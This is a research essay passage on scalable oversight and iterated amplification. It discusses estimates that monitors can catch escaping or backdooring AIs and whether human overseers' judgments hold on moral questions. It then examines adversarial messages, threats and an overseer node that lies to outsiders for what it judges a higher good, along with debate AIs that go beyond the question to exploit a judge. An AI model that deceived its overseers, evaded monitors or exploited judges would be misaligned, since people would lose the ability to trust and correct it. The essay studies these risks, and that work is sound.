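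From these lines they estimated the success of *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. More steps make each gap smaller but add more chances to fail. The table gives the estimated success rates for a final system 400 points above the first overseer, using the best number of steps for each game.

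| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

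A judge guessing at random would be right half the time, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks. As the gap widens further, the debate rate settles near 50% and the other rates keep falling.

Some results from the individual games were more encouraging. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, skill at oversight rose faster with general ability than skill at evading it. In Backdoor Code, stronger models wrote more working backdoors, but these were no harder to spot. These results give some support to strengthening the overseer, which is what amplification tries to do.

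The success rates are projections, since the models only played single steps, and a real chain could carry errors from one step to the next. The overseers were also models, not people, and the Houdinis deceived them on the researchers' instructions. Amplification's assistants might be honest, in which case these rates would be too pessimistic. Above all, the games measure detection. The researchers could score the auditor's answer because a program either contains the planted flaw or it doesn't, but they would have no comparable way to score H's verdict on the star plan.

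### A proof that nobody has read

Mathematicians have recently shown that people can sometimes rely on work far too long for anyone to follow. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that the proof was released without an ordinary paper, as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Landymore called it almost unreadable in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

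A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), without needing to understand the argument. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several checkers had accepted the proof. According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to check every proof, and its developers recommend using outside checkers as well in case the kernel has a bug. Breitner had just written one that comes with a proof of its own reliability. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors.

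People still had to judge whether the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. That statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully. People can get this step wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it doesn't exclude zero. It also notes that OpenAI had recently released 290 theorems with Lean code, and that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem.

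A computer could check some things about the star plan in this way, such as whether the software that steers the ships meets its specification. But no checker exists that can tell whether the plan is good. Someone would first have to define "good" exactly, including whether a copied mind counts as a person, and H was supposed to make that judgment.

A mistake at that point could also be harder to notice than the one about Fermat's theorem. Nobody can prove the false version of the theorem, so failing to find a proof would be a warning. A bad definition of what makes a plan good might give no warning. If the definition of a person left out copies, a proof that the plan kills nobody could pass every check even though the plan deleted half a million minds per settlement.

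## Do human judgments hold on moral and philosophical questions nobody has faced?

The star plan can't go ahead responsibly without some answer to the philosophical question of whether a copied mind counts as a person. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) argues more generally that the long-term future will go well only if people, or their AIs, get many hard philosophical questions right.

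Dai lists five ways this could happen and doubts that any would work without something going wrong. The weaknesses in the table come from that post, the discussion under it and Dai's companion post, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019).

| Way to get the philosophy right | Weakness |
|---|---|
| People answer the important questions first and program the answers into the AI | People have worked on some of these questions for thousands of years without a final answer |
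| People learn how philosophical reasoning works, as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in | Dai sees only a small chance of this before powerful AI arrives |
| The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or consults simulated people | The AI may copy people's mistakes or learn the wrong lesson from a few examples |
| Humanity stops technological progress before settling space and reflects for thousands or millions of years | Competitors would all have to stop |
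| AIs stay corrigible to their users, and the users who care about philosophy work on it over time | Something may corrupt those users' values before they finish |

An amplified human belongs mainly in the third row, because the AI learns to answer hard questions by imitating H and H's helpers. It also belongs partly in the last row, because Christiano hopes the system will stay corrigible. In both cases, H has to judge well on questions H has never met, or at least notice when something is wrong.

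One reader called Dai's list an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that the list covered only the approaches people had thought of so far, but that if every plausible approach looks difficult, that is some evidence the problem is difficult. Another reader asked whether a pretty good future might need much less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai agreed that people might get lucky in this way but didn't want to rely on it.

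The companion post gives a reason to think philosophy is especially hard to learn by imitation. In Dai's rough model, a philosopher proposes ideas, evaluates them, and gradually changes in ways that affect later proposals and evaluations. A machine might learn to evaluate ideas, but it would have few examples of people proposing really new ones, and nobody can observe the gradual changes inside a philosopher's head. Amplification makes these changes harder to keep because every copy of H starts fresh. If ten years of thinking about copied minds would make H wiser, the copies in the tree would have to pass that wisdom along in written messages.

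Dai also sees philosophy as the way people cope with distributional shift, beginning with the confusion they feel at an unfamiliar question. If this works reliably, irrelevant changes to a question should have little effect on trained philosophers' judgments.

### Order effects in professional philosophers

Human judgments don't hold steady, at least on the moral cases that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman have tested. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral cases in different orders, and found that the order changed both groups' answers by similar amounts. Their follow-up, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), gave the experts a better chance of resisting this effect by using cases so famous that most philosophers would recognise them. It compared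 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

Each person read two versions of the trolley problem in random order. One was Switch, where someone saves five people by diverting a runaway boxcar onto a track where it will kill one. The other was either Push, where someone saves the five by pushing a hiker in front of the boxcar, or Drop, where a lever drops a person into its path. People rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

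On average, people rated Switch slightly good (3.2) when they read it first and slightly bad (4.2) when they read it after the other case. When Switch came first, 24% of people gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. Order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two cases the same went from 26% to 56% depending on order, compared with 42% to 52% among other philosophers. The larger shift among the ethics specialists could be due to chance, but they showed no sign of being less affected by order.

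Wording had an even larger effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked people to choose between a safe programme and a gamble in a disaster that would otherwise kill hundreds. For example, the safe programme might save 200 of 800 people for certain, while the gamble had a one in four chance of saving all 800. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options gave the number who would die, compared with 32% when equivalent options gave the number who would be saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

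The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long (a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49), but the order and wording of the cases affected their judgments just as much. Being familiar with the problems, claiming expertise in them or reporting a stable opinion beforehand made no detectable difference to these effects either.

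The evidence that the order of cases affects which general principles philosophers endorse is weaker. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the view that it's worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. Of those who saw the cases in the opposite order, 46% did. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect had disappeared.

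Some of these shifts may be reasonable. Someone might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme look better. But then the wording should have had the same effect on the second disaster people read about, where their choices instead moved closer to an even split. Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave open whether some other explanation could make the shifts rational. They also say that their results surprised them, and they still doubt that someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on trolley problems, would answer differently if the cases came in a different order. A guest post at Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, reports that later studies have confirmed the findings.

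An H who had spent years studying copied minds might be steadier than these philosophers, and a minute or two of thought is a poor test of careful reflection. But the philosophers already knew the questions they were answering, while H's would be new. Unlike a single philosopher, the tree can give the same cases to fresh copies of H in both orders and compare the results. If the order mattered, this would reveal it, but H would still have to decide which answer to keep.

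### Very large numbers

People also have trouble responding to quantity. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answer barely changed when the number of birds rose a hundredfold. It was about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Economists dispute what this means, partly because the survey also described all three numbers as small shares of the bird population, at most about 2%.

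The star plan deletes half a million minds at each of forty settlements, twenty million in total. H may find both numbers horrifying and feel no difference between them. An assistant can do the multiplication, but H still has to decide whether a million good lives are worth a million times as much as one. Multiplying the value of one life by the number of lives seems to fix a weak sense of scale, but it also commits H to a controversial position in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy concerned with how many people there should be and how well they should live.

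### Three plans in a circle

Suppose H can set up each settlement in one of three ways. Assume for now that every mind counts separately and that we can measure how well a life goes. A wonderful life scores 100 and a life barely worth living scores 1.

| Plan | Who lives there | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10,000 minds at 100 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Mixed | The same 10,000 at 101, plus 990,000 others at 1 | 2,000,000 | 2 |
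| Equal | 1,000,000 minds at 3 | 3,000,000 | 3 |

Mixed seems better than Small, because the original 10,000 are slightly better off and everyone added has a life worth living. Equal seems better than Mixed, because it has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. But Small seems better than Equal, because 10,000 wonderful lives seem better than a million lives that are only just worth living.

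Many people find each of these judgments compelling, but together they form a cycle. If "better than" works like "taller than", at least one of them must be wrong. The example is a variant of the mere addition paradox, which Derek Parfit presented in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Philosophers still disagree about which judgment to give up.

Now suppose that an assistant asks H to compare two plans, and then to compare the winner with the one left over.

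- If H starts with Small and Mixed, Mixed wins and then loses to Equal.
- If H starts with Mixed and Equal, Equal wins and then loses to Small.
- If H starts with Small and Equal, Small wins and then loses to Mixed.

Any of the three plans can win, and whoever picks the first comparison determines the result. The assistant doesn't have to lie, and H answers sincerely every time.

A person who remembered the earlier answers might notice the circle. They might also adjust a later answer to fit an earlier one, as the trolley participants tended to do with Switch. That would break the circle, but the order of the questions would determine where. Fresh copies of H don't remember the earlier answers, so they can complete the circle unless the messages between them include the previous comparisons.

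The obvious fix is to show one node all three comparisons. Carlsmith says philosophers normally handle such cases by going back and forth between their intuitions and a more systematic theory, giving weight to the intuitions but dropping some when necessary. H could do this too, but several theories could emerge, and the one H settles on might depend on whether H began with the wonderful lives in Small or the inequality in Mixed.

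Copied minds make this worse, because the example assumed that every mind counts separately. Suppose an assistant first tells H about one copy who wakes up on the ship and misses her daughter. H may decide that she is a person, and then see deleting half a million defective copies as mass killing. If the assistant instead starts with a technician restoring a damaged record from a backup, H may see the same deletion as a repair. Nobody seems to have tested people on these cases, but they have the same structure as Switch and Push, where one case changes how people see the next.

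The answer also affects the choice between the three plans. If the extra 990,000 minds in Mixed are exact duplicates, and H thinks duplicates count only once, adding them does almost no good. H might then reject Mixed without facing the paradox. Whether H is asked about duplicates before or after comparing the plans could therefore change which settlement gets built, even though H's underlying values are the same in both cases.

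### Arguments about where values come from

So far H has kept the same values but applied them inconsistently. Dale and Saad study arguments that could make H give up many of those values at once. An *evolutionary debunking argument* starts from the claim that natural selection shaped what people care about. Selection favours whatever helps creatures reproduce, whether or not it matches the moral truth. The conclusion is that people have no good reason to trust their values.

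To explain the idea, Dale and Saad describe someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it.

Some of these arguments might improve H's judgment. In one of Dale and Saad's examples, people turn out to be biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation available to their ancestors, not because they have noticed anything morally inferior about such minds. If H learned this, H would have good reason to stop leaving the copies out. Other arguments would undermine every moral belief H has, including the belief that killing is wrong.

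It may be hard to accept the modest kind without going further. Someone might argue against favouring one's own species because it is a form of tribalism. Dale and Saad worry that an AI trained to accept this argument could go on to discard other attachments with tribal origins, such as the special importance of friends and family. H could make the same mistake. Dale and Saad also point out that a system might handle any single argument of this kind well but go wrong after a long series of them.

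An argument can change H's judgments without being sound. Dale and Saad call the standing of debunking arguments "extremely controversial", so most experts wouldn't agree with H whether H accepted or rejected one. It's also unclear whether such a change would count as drift, for the same reason as with Carlsmith's novel that turns altruists into egoists.

Dale and Saad apply this to iterated amplification. If training leaves out such arguments, the final system might behave well until it first meets one and then abandon its values. If training includes them, H has to split judging them into smaller questions. A node can easily check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The difficult part depends on connected questions in ethics, the theory of knowledge and the philosophy of science, and Dale and Saad expect that answering these separately would distort the result. They add that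 adding workers can make such a problem harder, because each one may follow a different false lead or use words differently.

They advise leaning toward changing values too little. A system that ignores a good argument can accept it later, while one that accepts a bad argument might cause a disaster before it can correct the mistake. This makes sense if the overseers can safely wait. In the star plan, though, the old values might be the ones that lead H to approve the deletions, so keeping those values would be cautious only if H also delayed the launch.

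Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AIs with deliberately different moral outlooks, which could act only if most or all of its members agreed. They hope a bad argument that persuades some members won't persuade the rest. Copies of one H wouldn't give this protection, because they share an outlook.

### Leaving the philosophy for later

In the discussion of Dai's 2019 post, Shah replied that people can leave much of this work until they have AI to help them. Overseers who care about philosophy will worry about value drift, as many people already do. If they make this clear to a corrigible AI, and are cautious enough themselves, it should try not to corrupt their values. Any method people could use now to make philosophical progress should then be easier with the AI's help.

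Dai answered that people can want to be cautious without knowing how. A corrigible AI in a fast-moving world may need to ask H about many things, and some of the questions could themselves change H's values. Shah suggested that the AI could hold back the risky questions until it had helped H develop a theory of what corrupts values. But the AI would need to recognise the risky questions before it had that theory. It could probably spot a request to watch propaganda, but it might miss a question that looks harmless, such as "Is this a repair?"

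They also disagreed about whether AI would help philosophy as much as it helps technology. Shah expected AI to have roughly the same balance of abilities as people. He thought philosophy might even catch up a little, since AI can learn from a lot of philosophical writing and humans are only just capable of doing philosophy. Dai replied that there is far more scientific writing, and that without experiments to correct it, an AI doing philosophy could more easily go "off the rails". Companies also have more reason to pay for technical ability.

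Dai accepted that AI might become good at philosophy for the same reason humans did, whatever that reason is, but thought it risky to count on this because it would be hard to know whether an AI that seemed to be helping really was. Shah agreed that this was a strong argument. He stayed optimistic but admitted that he had no good arguments for his optimism. His best one was that over the past few centuries philosophy seems to have improved the world faster than technology has upset people's values. But he pointed out that if something had corrupted our ancestors' values, we wouldn't see the change as corruption.

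Christiano hopes for a more explicit method. In the same discussion, Dai describes this as the search for a "small core of corrigible and universal reasoning". The core would be a few basic ways of thinking that copies of H could combine to work through any question while staying corrigible. With that core, H wouldn't need to start with a reliable opinion about copied minds, because the copies could work one out together. People could also examine the method in advance, which is easier than checking every answer it gives.

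Dai considers finding this core a philosophical problem in its own right. Testing might not be enough to show that someone had found it. In the discussion of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, a reader suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with one another and with protected human reasoning. The reader thought something like HCH was a good candidate for the human reasoning, though it might have bugs. Dai replied that the models could fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody would test for, because nobody had yet realised they exist. For example, few people fifty years ago would have thought to include a case about deleting half a batch of settlers.

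### Can AI do philosophy?

Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026). Adelstein wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. It gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and Adelstein thinks that even AIs that fell short would probably get closer than humans do. Adelstein thinks people know some philosophical truths even though evolution didn't select them for it, and AI developers could aim for this ability directly. They might also produce AIs without some common human biases, such as the neglect of scale.

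One of Adelstein's proposals closely resembles amplification. Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, and developers use the grades to improve the AIs. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. The graders should judge the quality of the reasoning and try not to reward agreement with their own views. This works only if people and AIs can recognise philosophy better than their own.

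Adelstein thinks human judgments usually hold, because it's easier to recognise that Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at that level. A reader of the essay at Forethought replied that this was "not at all obvious". Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought's podcast, was also sceptical that AIs can keep evaluating their successors as well as the plan needs. The trolley experiments give these doubts some support. If the order in which philosophers read two essays affects their grades, the first AIs will learn the distortion from those grades and pass it on. But grading an argument is a different task from rating a trolley case, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier research in which philosophers did unusually well at evaluating arguments and evidence.

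*AI philosophy competition* (2026), which is now under way, should provide a little evidence on the easiest part of this question. It offers $11,000 in prizes, and its judges include the philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. Entrants must explain how they produced each essay. The results are due at the end of January and will show how far AI can impress leading philosophers, which is a much lower bar than showing that they can recognise work beyond their own level.

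The proposal Adelstein finds most promising, from the researcher Carl Shulman, relies less on philosophers' grades. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to follow different rules of reasoning. Some might give more weight to intuitions and others to simple theories. People would see which AIs did best in subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask those AIs about ethics.

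Adelstein admits the best rules for mathematics might not be the best rules for ethics. An AI could reason perfectly and still go wrong because it began with bad moral intuitions. We couldn't tell from its success at proving theorems whether it had the right view of copied minds. A reader suggested correcting for such differences by asking whether the AIs' basic philosophical rules seem plausible in themselves. That might help, but people would have to make that judgment, and they could disagree as much as they do about population ethics. Dai thinks a real solution needs a breakthrough that gives us an account of the right way to reflect on values, convincing enough for everyone to accept.

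## Could a message or an argument turn the overseer against the task?

In the philosophical cases so far, H was always trying to help. A message could also make H stop cooperating, where cooperating includes being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. Christiano calls such a message an *attack*. The definition depends only on the message's effect, so an attack can be true and doesn't need an author.

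In 2016, two years before Dai's posts, Christiano warned that searching hard for things a person would approve of would tend to find the flaws in their judgment. He proposes measuring security by how difficult it is to find an input that causes bad behaviour. If finding one is hard enough, nobody will encounter one in practice, even if many exist.

### Three hypothetical weaknesses

Suppose H fails badly on reading a particular phrase, such as Christiano's arbitrary example, "not playing solitaire". In a harsher version, just thinking of the phrase makes H fail without warning, so H might fail after reading the first few letters and guessing the rest. The defenders can't rely on finding and blocking the phrase, because the attacker may be much smarter than they are, so they need a defence that works even if they never learn what the weakness is. Christiano suggests that nodes could handle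 messages in small pieces and behave somewhat randomly, so that an outsider can't easily make a rare phrase appear. This wouldn't help with a phrase as ordinary as "one more", but an overseer who fails on that wasn't secure enough to begin with.

An argument could also convince H without giving H a good reason. H may judge human arguments well enough that hearing them usually makes H's beliefs more accurate, but this might not be true of arguments from something much smarter than a person. In the extreme case, such arguments could lead H to almost any position. Handling individual words carefully doesn't protect against this, because some node eventually has to judge the argument.

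The third weakness is a broken intuition. H can answer some questions in twenty seconds but can't explain the answers any further. Most of these answers may be right, but a few are extremely unreliable. Christiano imagines someone who panics over a thought experiment about simulations and torture and gives an irrational answer. An attacker could build an argument whose most important step depends on H's worst intuition. In the star plan, that step might be whether a stored record feels to H like a person.

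To guard against this, Christiano would ask H about many random variants of the case, look for reasons to distrust the intuition, and treat H's reaction as only one piece of evidence. Random variants would expose an intuition that depends on the wording, but not one that is wrong about every version, as would happen if no description of a stored mind ever felt to H like a description of a person. Christiano says that if an intuition passes all these tests, it's no longer clear why it should count as a weakness.

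### An argument that survives inspection

He runs into the same difficulty with compelling arguments. If you learn that tomorrow you will hear an argument, judge it correctly and come to believe X, you might as well believe X now. But if you learn exactly how the argument will persuade you, and you don't think it should, then something is wrong with the way you will judge it.

H can use this idea to check an argument:

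1. A copy of H reads an argument for launching the star plan and finds it convincing.
2. A copy reads a record of the steps, such as "I concluded that x follows from a and b", and asks whether they should have convinced anyone.
3. A copy reviews that review in the same way, and so on.

A bad argument could pass the second step if one of its small inferences is unreasonably compelling. Splitting that inference into smaller parts might expose the problem. The reviewer could also be wrong about whether such a series of steps should persuade anyone. An attacker might then construct an argument that convinces H, the record of which convinces the reviewer, and so on at every level. Christiano describes this as a kind of *fixed point*, since further inspection never changes the verdict.

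One reading is that the fixed point limits any defence that works by inspection. However many times the defenders strengthen the system, attacking it can't become harder than finding one such argument. The other is that a good argument should work this way, with H finding it convincing, understanding why, and still approving after examining the whole process. Christiano leans toward the second reading. He grants that a plainly wrong argument could have this property, but has "a really hard time constructing a plausible example".

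But people can approve of bad reasoning when they use that same reasoning to review it. Imagine a gambler who believes that whatever has failed many times is due to succeed. The belief has lost the gambler money every week for years. When a friend asks whether it's time to drop it, the gambler replies that it has failed so often that it's bound to work next week. More review won't help, because the gambler uses the same rule each time. The gambler will eventually run out of money, but a moral argument may never face a check like that. If Carlsmith's imaginary novel turned someone into an egoist, that person could review the change by an egoist's standards and approve of it every time.

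The choice of reviewer therefore matters, and the tree can use copies of H who have never read the argument. One of them could read a description of how the argument persuades people, with its conclusion left out, and judge whether that method is a good way to settle a question about copied minds. If only the converted copies approve of the method, that is a reason for suspicion. But a description detailed enough to judge may also convert its reader.

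In the discussion of Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a reader noticed that several kinds of behaviour might satisfy HCH's recursive definition. In one such fixed point, every person receives a "universal answer" that makes them return that same answer. The definition has to rule out bad solutions like this one. A universal answer only has to make people repeat it, so unlike the self-endorsing argument, it doesn't have to survive inspection.

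### Udell's adversarial questions

In a paper on this problem, David Udell describes three classes of *adversarial questions*, which change a node's goals so much that it stops answering in good faith. The node might then alter its answers to manipulate the nodes above it.

The first is ideological arguments, which certainly exist, since books and speeches have led many people to abandon their old goals and fight for new ones. Udell thinks the process can cope with them if its designers choose H carefully, warn H about such arguments, and use H's judgment only when H is in a serious research frame of mind. Keeping messages short might also help. Udell doesn't rule out that a 280-character message could convert someone, but that is much harder than converting someone with a book. Joe Collman, an AI safety researcher, replied that the first message only has to make the reader ask a question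 that continues the conversion.

Udell worries more about threats. A node might use a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, to check its model of the world for bad consequences. The program could return what looks like a proof that someone will make many copies of H suffer unless H gives a certain answer. If H couldn't find a mistake in the proof, H might give in, even if it had been warned about this kind of trap.

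Nobody has yet found a convincing threat of this kind, as Udell acknowledges. A proof can't make a threat credible by itself, because it has to start from assumptions about who would carry out the threat and whether they could, and H can doubt those assumptions. H could also resolve never to change an answer because of a threat, which would give people less reason to make one, though it's harder to know whether a frightened person would keep to this.

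The third class covers anything else that an unconstrained search might turn up. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10⁴⁰¹ possible messages of 280 characters. Nearly all are nonsense, and most of the meaningful ones express ideas that nobody has ever had. Udell suspects that some messages could change a reader's goals, perhaps even without expressing an idea, much as flashing lights can trigger a seizure without conveying any information.

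### Do such messages exist?

Udell thinks so because human brains didn't evolve to be secure, and people have explored only a tiny part of what anyone could write. It would be remarkable if we had already found the most powerful messages. This is plausible, but a single such message would be enough to make the claim true. If one in 10³⁰⁰ of the 280-character messages were an attack, there would be 10¹⁰¹ attacks, but nobody would ever find one by luck.

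The comparison with seizures is also weak. A seizure stops someone from functioning, whereas an attack that turns H into a capable saboteur has to change H's goals and leave H's other abilities intact, which is a much more specific effect. A message that only made H fail would be more like a seizure, and easier for other nodes to notice.

Udell also argues that people have thought and written a great deal but produced few inputs that reliably convert a careful reader, so ordinary human thinking seems to be an inefficient way of finding them. If H and the helpers think in human ways and avoid open-ended computer searches, they should meet few attacks. Udell would make this restriction one of the rules for H.

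Christiano has suggested a way to test part of this. A person writing a message every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 in a year, and ten people would produce two million. Christiano guesses that if they tried to make the messages dangerous, they would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. Their work could therefore test whether an attack is likely to appear among 100 million random messages. He would be surprised if they defeated a careful overseer. He feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ messages would contain no attack, but would feel unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

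Even if 100 million random messages contained no attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 100 million, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a process that read a trillion similar messages might encounter about 30,000 attacks.

Random testing is even less reassuring when someone chooses the messages. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* discusses a simple experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that shows why. They trained a network to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After training on a million points, the network made no mistakes on 10 million samples.

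The network had still learned the wrong boundary, an ellipsoid, which is a sphere stretched or squashed along different axes. The correct boundary lies between the spheres in every direction, but along most of the ellipsoid's axes, the learned boundary lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so the network would misclassify some points on the spheres. Random testing missed these points because a random point in a high-dimensional space lies a little way along every axis, so the errors mostly cancel out. Someone who knew the learned boundary could find a mistake immediately by choosing a point along a bad axis.

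The experiment doesn't show whether H has similar weak spots, but it does undermine the argument that a long record of success makes H safe against a deliberate search. The human record also includes deliberate searches, since preachers, advertisers and propagandists have spent centuries looking for persuasive messages and learning from their audiences' reactions. Careful people have often resisted these messages, which is evidence about attacks that humans can find, but much weaker evidence about those that a far more capable searcher could find.

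### Luck, search and rivals

The danger depends heavily on how a message reaches H. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ four-word phrases. Suppose exactly one of them turns H against the task. If each of the 1.1 million nodes in the tree reads one random phrase, the chance that any node reads the harmful one is about one in 9 billion.

A node could raise the risk by running a search. If its program tries a trillion phrases, the chance that the bad one is among them rises to one in 10,000. If the program then shows H whichever phrase a model of H rates highest, it could select the bad one without anyone intending harm, as with the thousand drafts of the star plan.

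An outside adversary can use feedback to search much more efficiently. If H hesitates slightly whenever the next word is right, the adversary can find the words one at a time, in at most 40,000 tries. Christiano's magic phrase, in its harshest form, gives no such hint, because nothing happens until H reaches the whole phrase. Arguments are probably easier to improve in this way, since a reader can be slightly convinced. An adversary with a copy of a model that imitates H could also practise on the model in private instead of on H.

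Udell attributes to Christiano the intuition that deliberate defences should keep overcoming accidental dangers as the tree grows, because they use computing power more efficiently. This is a good reason for optimism about accidents, but less so about adversaries, who also use computing power deliberately.

Dai raised the problem, in a reply to Udell, that even if H's tree never runs a dangerous search, a rival AI outside it could. The rival could look for a message that seems innocent but leads some part of the tree to produce an adversarial question. For the star plan, the message might be a dull supply timetable. The first node would find nothing odd in it, but working through it would lead that node to ask the adversarial subquestion. Checking the timetable for suspicious content wouldn't help, because the harmful question appears only once the tree starts working on the timetable.

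Udell answered that the paper assumed a world where no adversary with AI help could yet send messages into the tree. That might be true of the use Udell had in mind, an early research assistant closed off from outsiders. A tree used to judge the star plan would need information from suppliers, astronomers and competing groups, so it couldn't rely on that assumption.

### Can H deceive people without any change in values?

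Udell and Dai both worried that messages could corrupt H, while Collman argued that H might mislead the people outside the tree even if H's values hadn't changed. Udell had written that if H wouldn't deliberately manipulate us, a system modelled on H wouldn't either. Collman compared this to assuming that someone who wouldn't do something today still wouldn't do it with a trillion dollars. More resources can give people new reasons to act, even if they care about the same things.

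In Collman's example, someone asks H for the capital of France. H knows that answering "42" will save the world and any other answer will doom it. H will answer "42", and we would probably want H to. H ignores the question because of good values, so good values can't guarantee that H will always do the task.

The star plan could create a more realistic conflict. Suppose a node discovers that correcting the copying errors means deleting half a million people per settlement, and expects the people outside to approve the launch anyway because they think of the copies as records. The node could report the deletions and object, or falsely report that copying is impossible. H has always cared about honesty and would never lie to get a water plan approved. But if H thinks saving half a million people matters more than telling the truth, H may lie here without any change in values.

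The discovery about the deletions was an attack by Christiano's definition, because it made the node stop being honest with the people who asked, even though the discovery was true and nobody planted it. The lie might not count as value drift, since H might endorse it after careful reflection. But the people outside would still have lost an overseer they could trust, and they couldn't easily tell this lie from one told by a node persuaded by a bad argument.

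Udell replied that the first system could be meek and work on whatever people asked, even poor questions, and that people could then use it to help design a better system. Collman had no objection to a meek system but saw no argument that this method would produce one. The case for trusting the tree is that it imitates H. To obey where H would disobey, it would have to stop imitating H, and we would need another reason to trust it in those cases. Blocking the forbidden answers might not work either, because an H with the same motives could look for a permitted way to send the same message.

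Collman applied a similar argument to debate in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*. Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?" One AI answers "4", and the other offers a detailed plan for reducing the risk of human extinction, with a convincing argument that rewarding this answer would be best for the world. The judge is instructed to choose the better answer to the question, but a judge who cares mainly about consequences may choose the plan.

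A reader objected that the judge could use the plan and still choose "4", since the judge sees the information whichever AI wins. Collman had anticipated part of this objection. The judge's choice also trains the AIs, so choosing the plan encourages them to offer more information like it. Throwing away the winning answer during training doesn't remove this motive for choosing the plan.

Collman's post discusses several other fixes. A judge who follows rules regardless of the consequences might help, but an AI could persuade that judge to care about consequences, and people may not want such rigid values in the system. Another AI could argue for following the rules, but it would sometimes lose. Restricting the answers to a fixed list seems to work in practice, but it makes the system much less useful. Collman was more than 99% confident that the problem arises with perfect play and human judges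 who care about consequences. He was about 70% sure that he hadn't missed a trivial fix and that the problem couldn't safely be ignored.

If the unrequested information really is the best thing for the world, receiving it may not be a disaster. Collman is mainly concerned about training, where people would lose the ability to guide the AIs by choosing the questions, and the AIs would have far more freedom to find answers that exploit the judge's biases. For example, a judge might be too easily impressed by a radical plan to save the world.

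H has a good reason to keep to the rules, even if H cares only about consequences. Every node is a copy of H, so a decision to lie whenever the stakes seem high enough is a policy for the whole tree. Suppose one node in 10,000 wrongly believes the stakes are high enough. In a tree of 1.1 million nodes, about 110 would be deceiving people for no good reason. The policy would also make H easier to attack, since an adversary could get a node to lie just by convincing it that the stakes were high.

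Another reason for restraint, which Collman discusses, is that breaking the rules could damage the training. He expects this reason to be decisive only when the benefit of breaking them isn't too large. In the star plan, a node that discovered the deletions would weigh those rules against twenty million lives.

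## How far would one corrupted judgment spread?

Nobody can screen out every bad argument, threat or irrational mood, so in a big enough tree some node will almost certainly go wrong. Suppose each node independently fails one time in a million, like Christiano's person who wants to watch the world burn on one day in a million. The chance that at least one of N nodes fails is then 1 − 0.999999ᴺ. With ten subquestions per node, this chance climbs quickly as the tree gets deeper.

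| Levels below the top | Nodes | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 111,111 | 10.5% |
| 6 | 1,111,111 | 67% |
| 7 | 11,111,111 | Over 99.99% |

A single failure matters only if it affects the final answer. A bad node can mislead the node that asked it a question and send bad questions to its own helpers, but it can't directly affect its neighbours. They are affected only if the node above accepts the bad answer and uses it in a question it asks them.

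In the worst case, a single bad answer spoils every answer that relies on it. If each answer relies on ten others, each round multiplies the failure rate by about ten, so a rate of one in a million becomes nearly one in ten after five rounds. Christiano therefore thinks the method needs some way of combining unreliable copies of H into a more reliable group.

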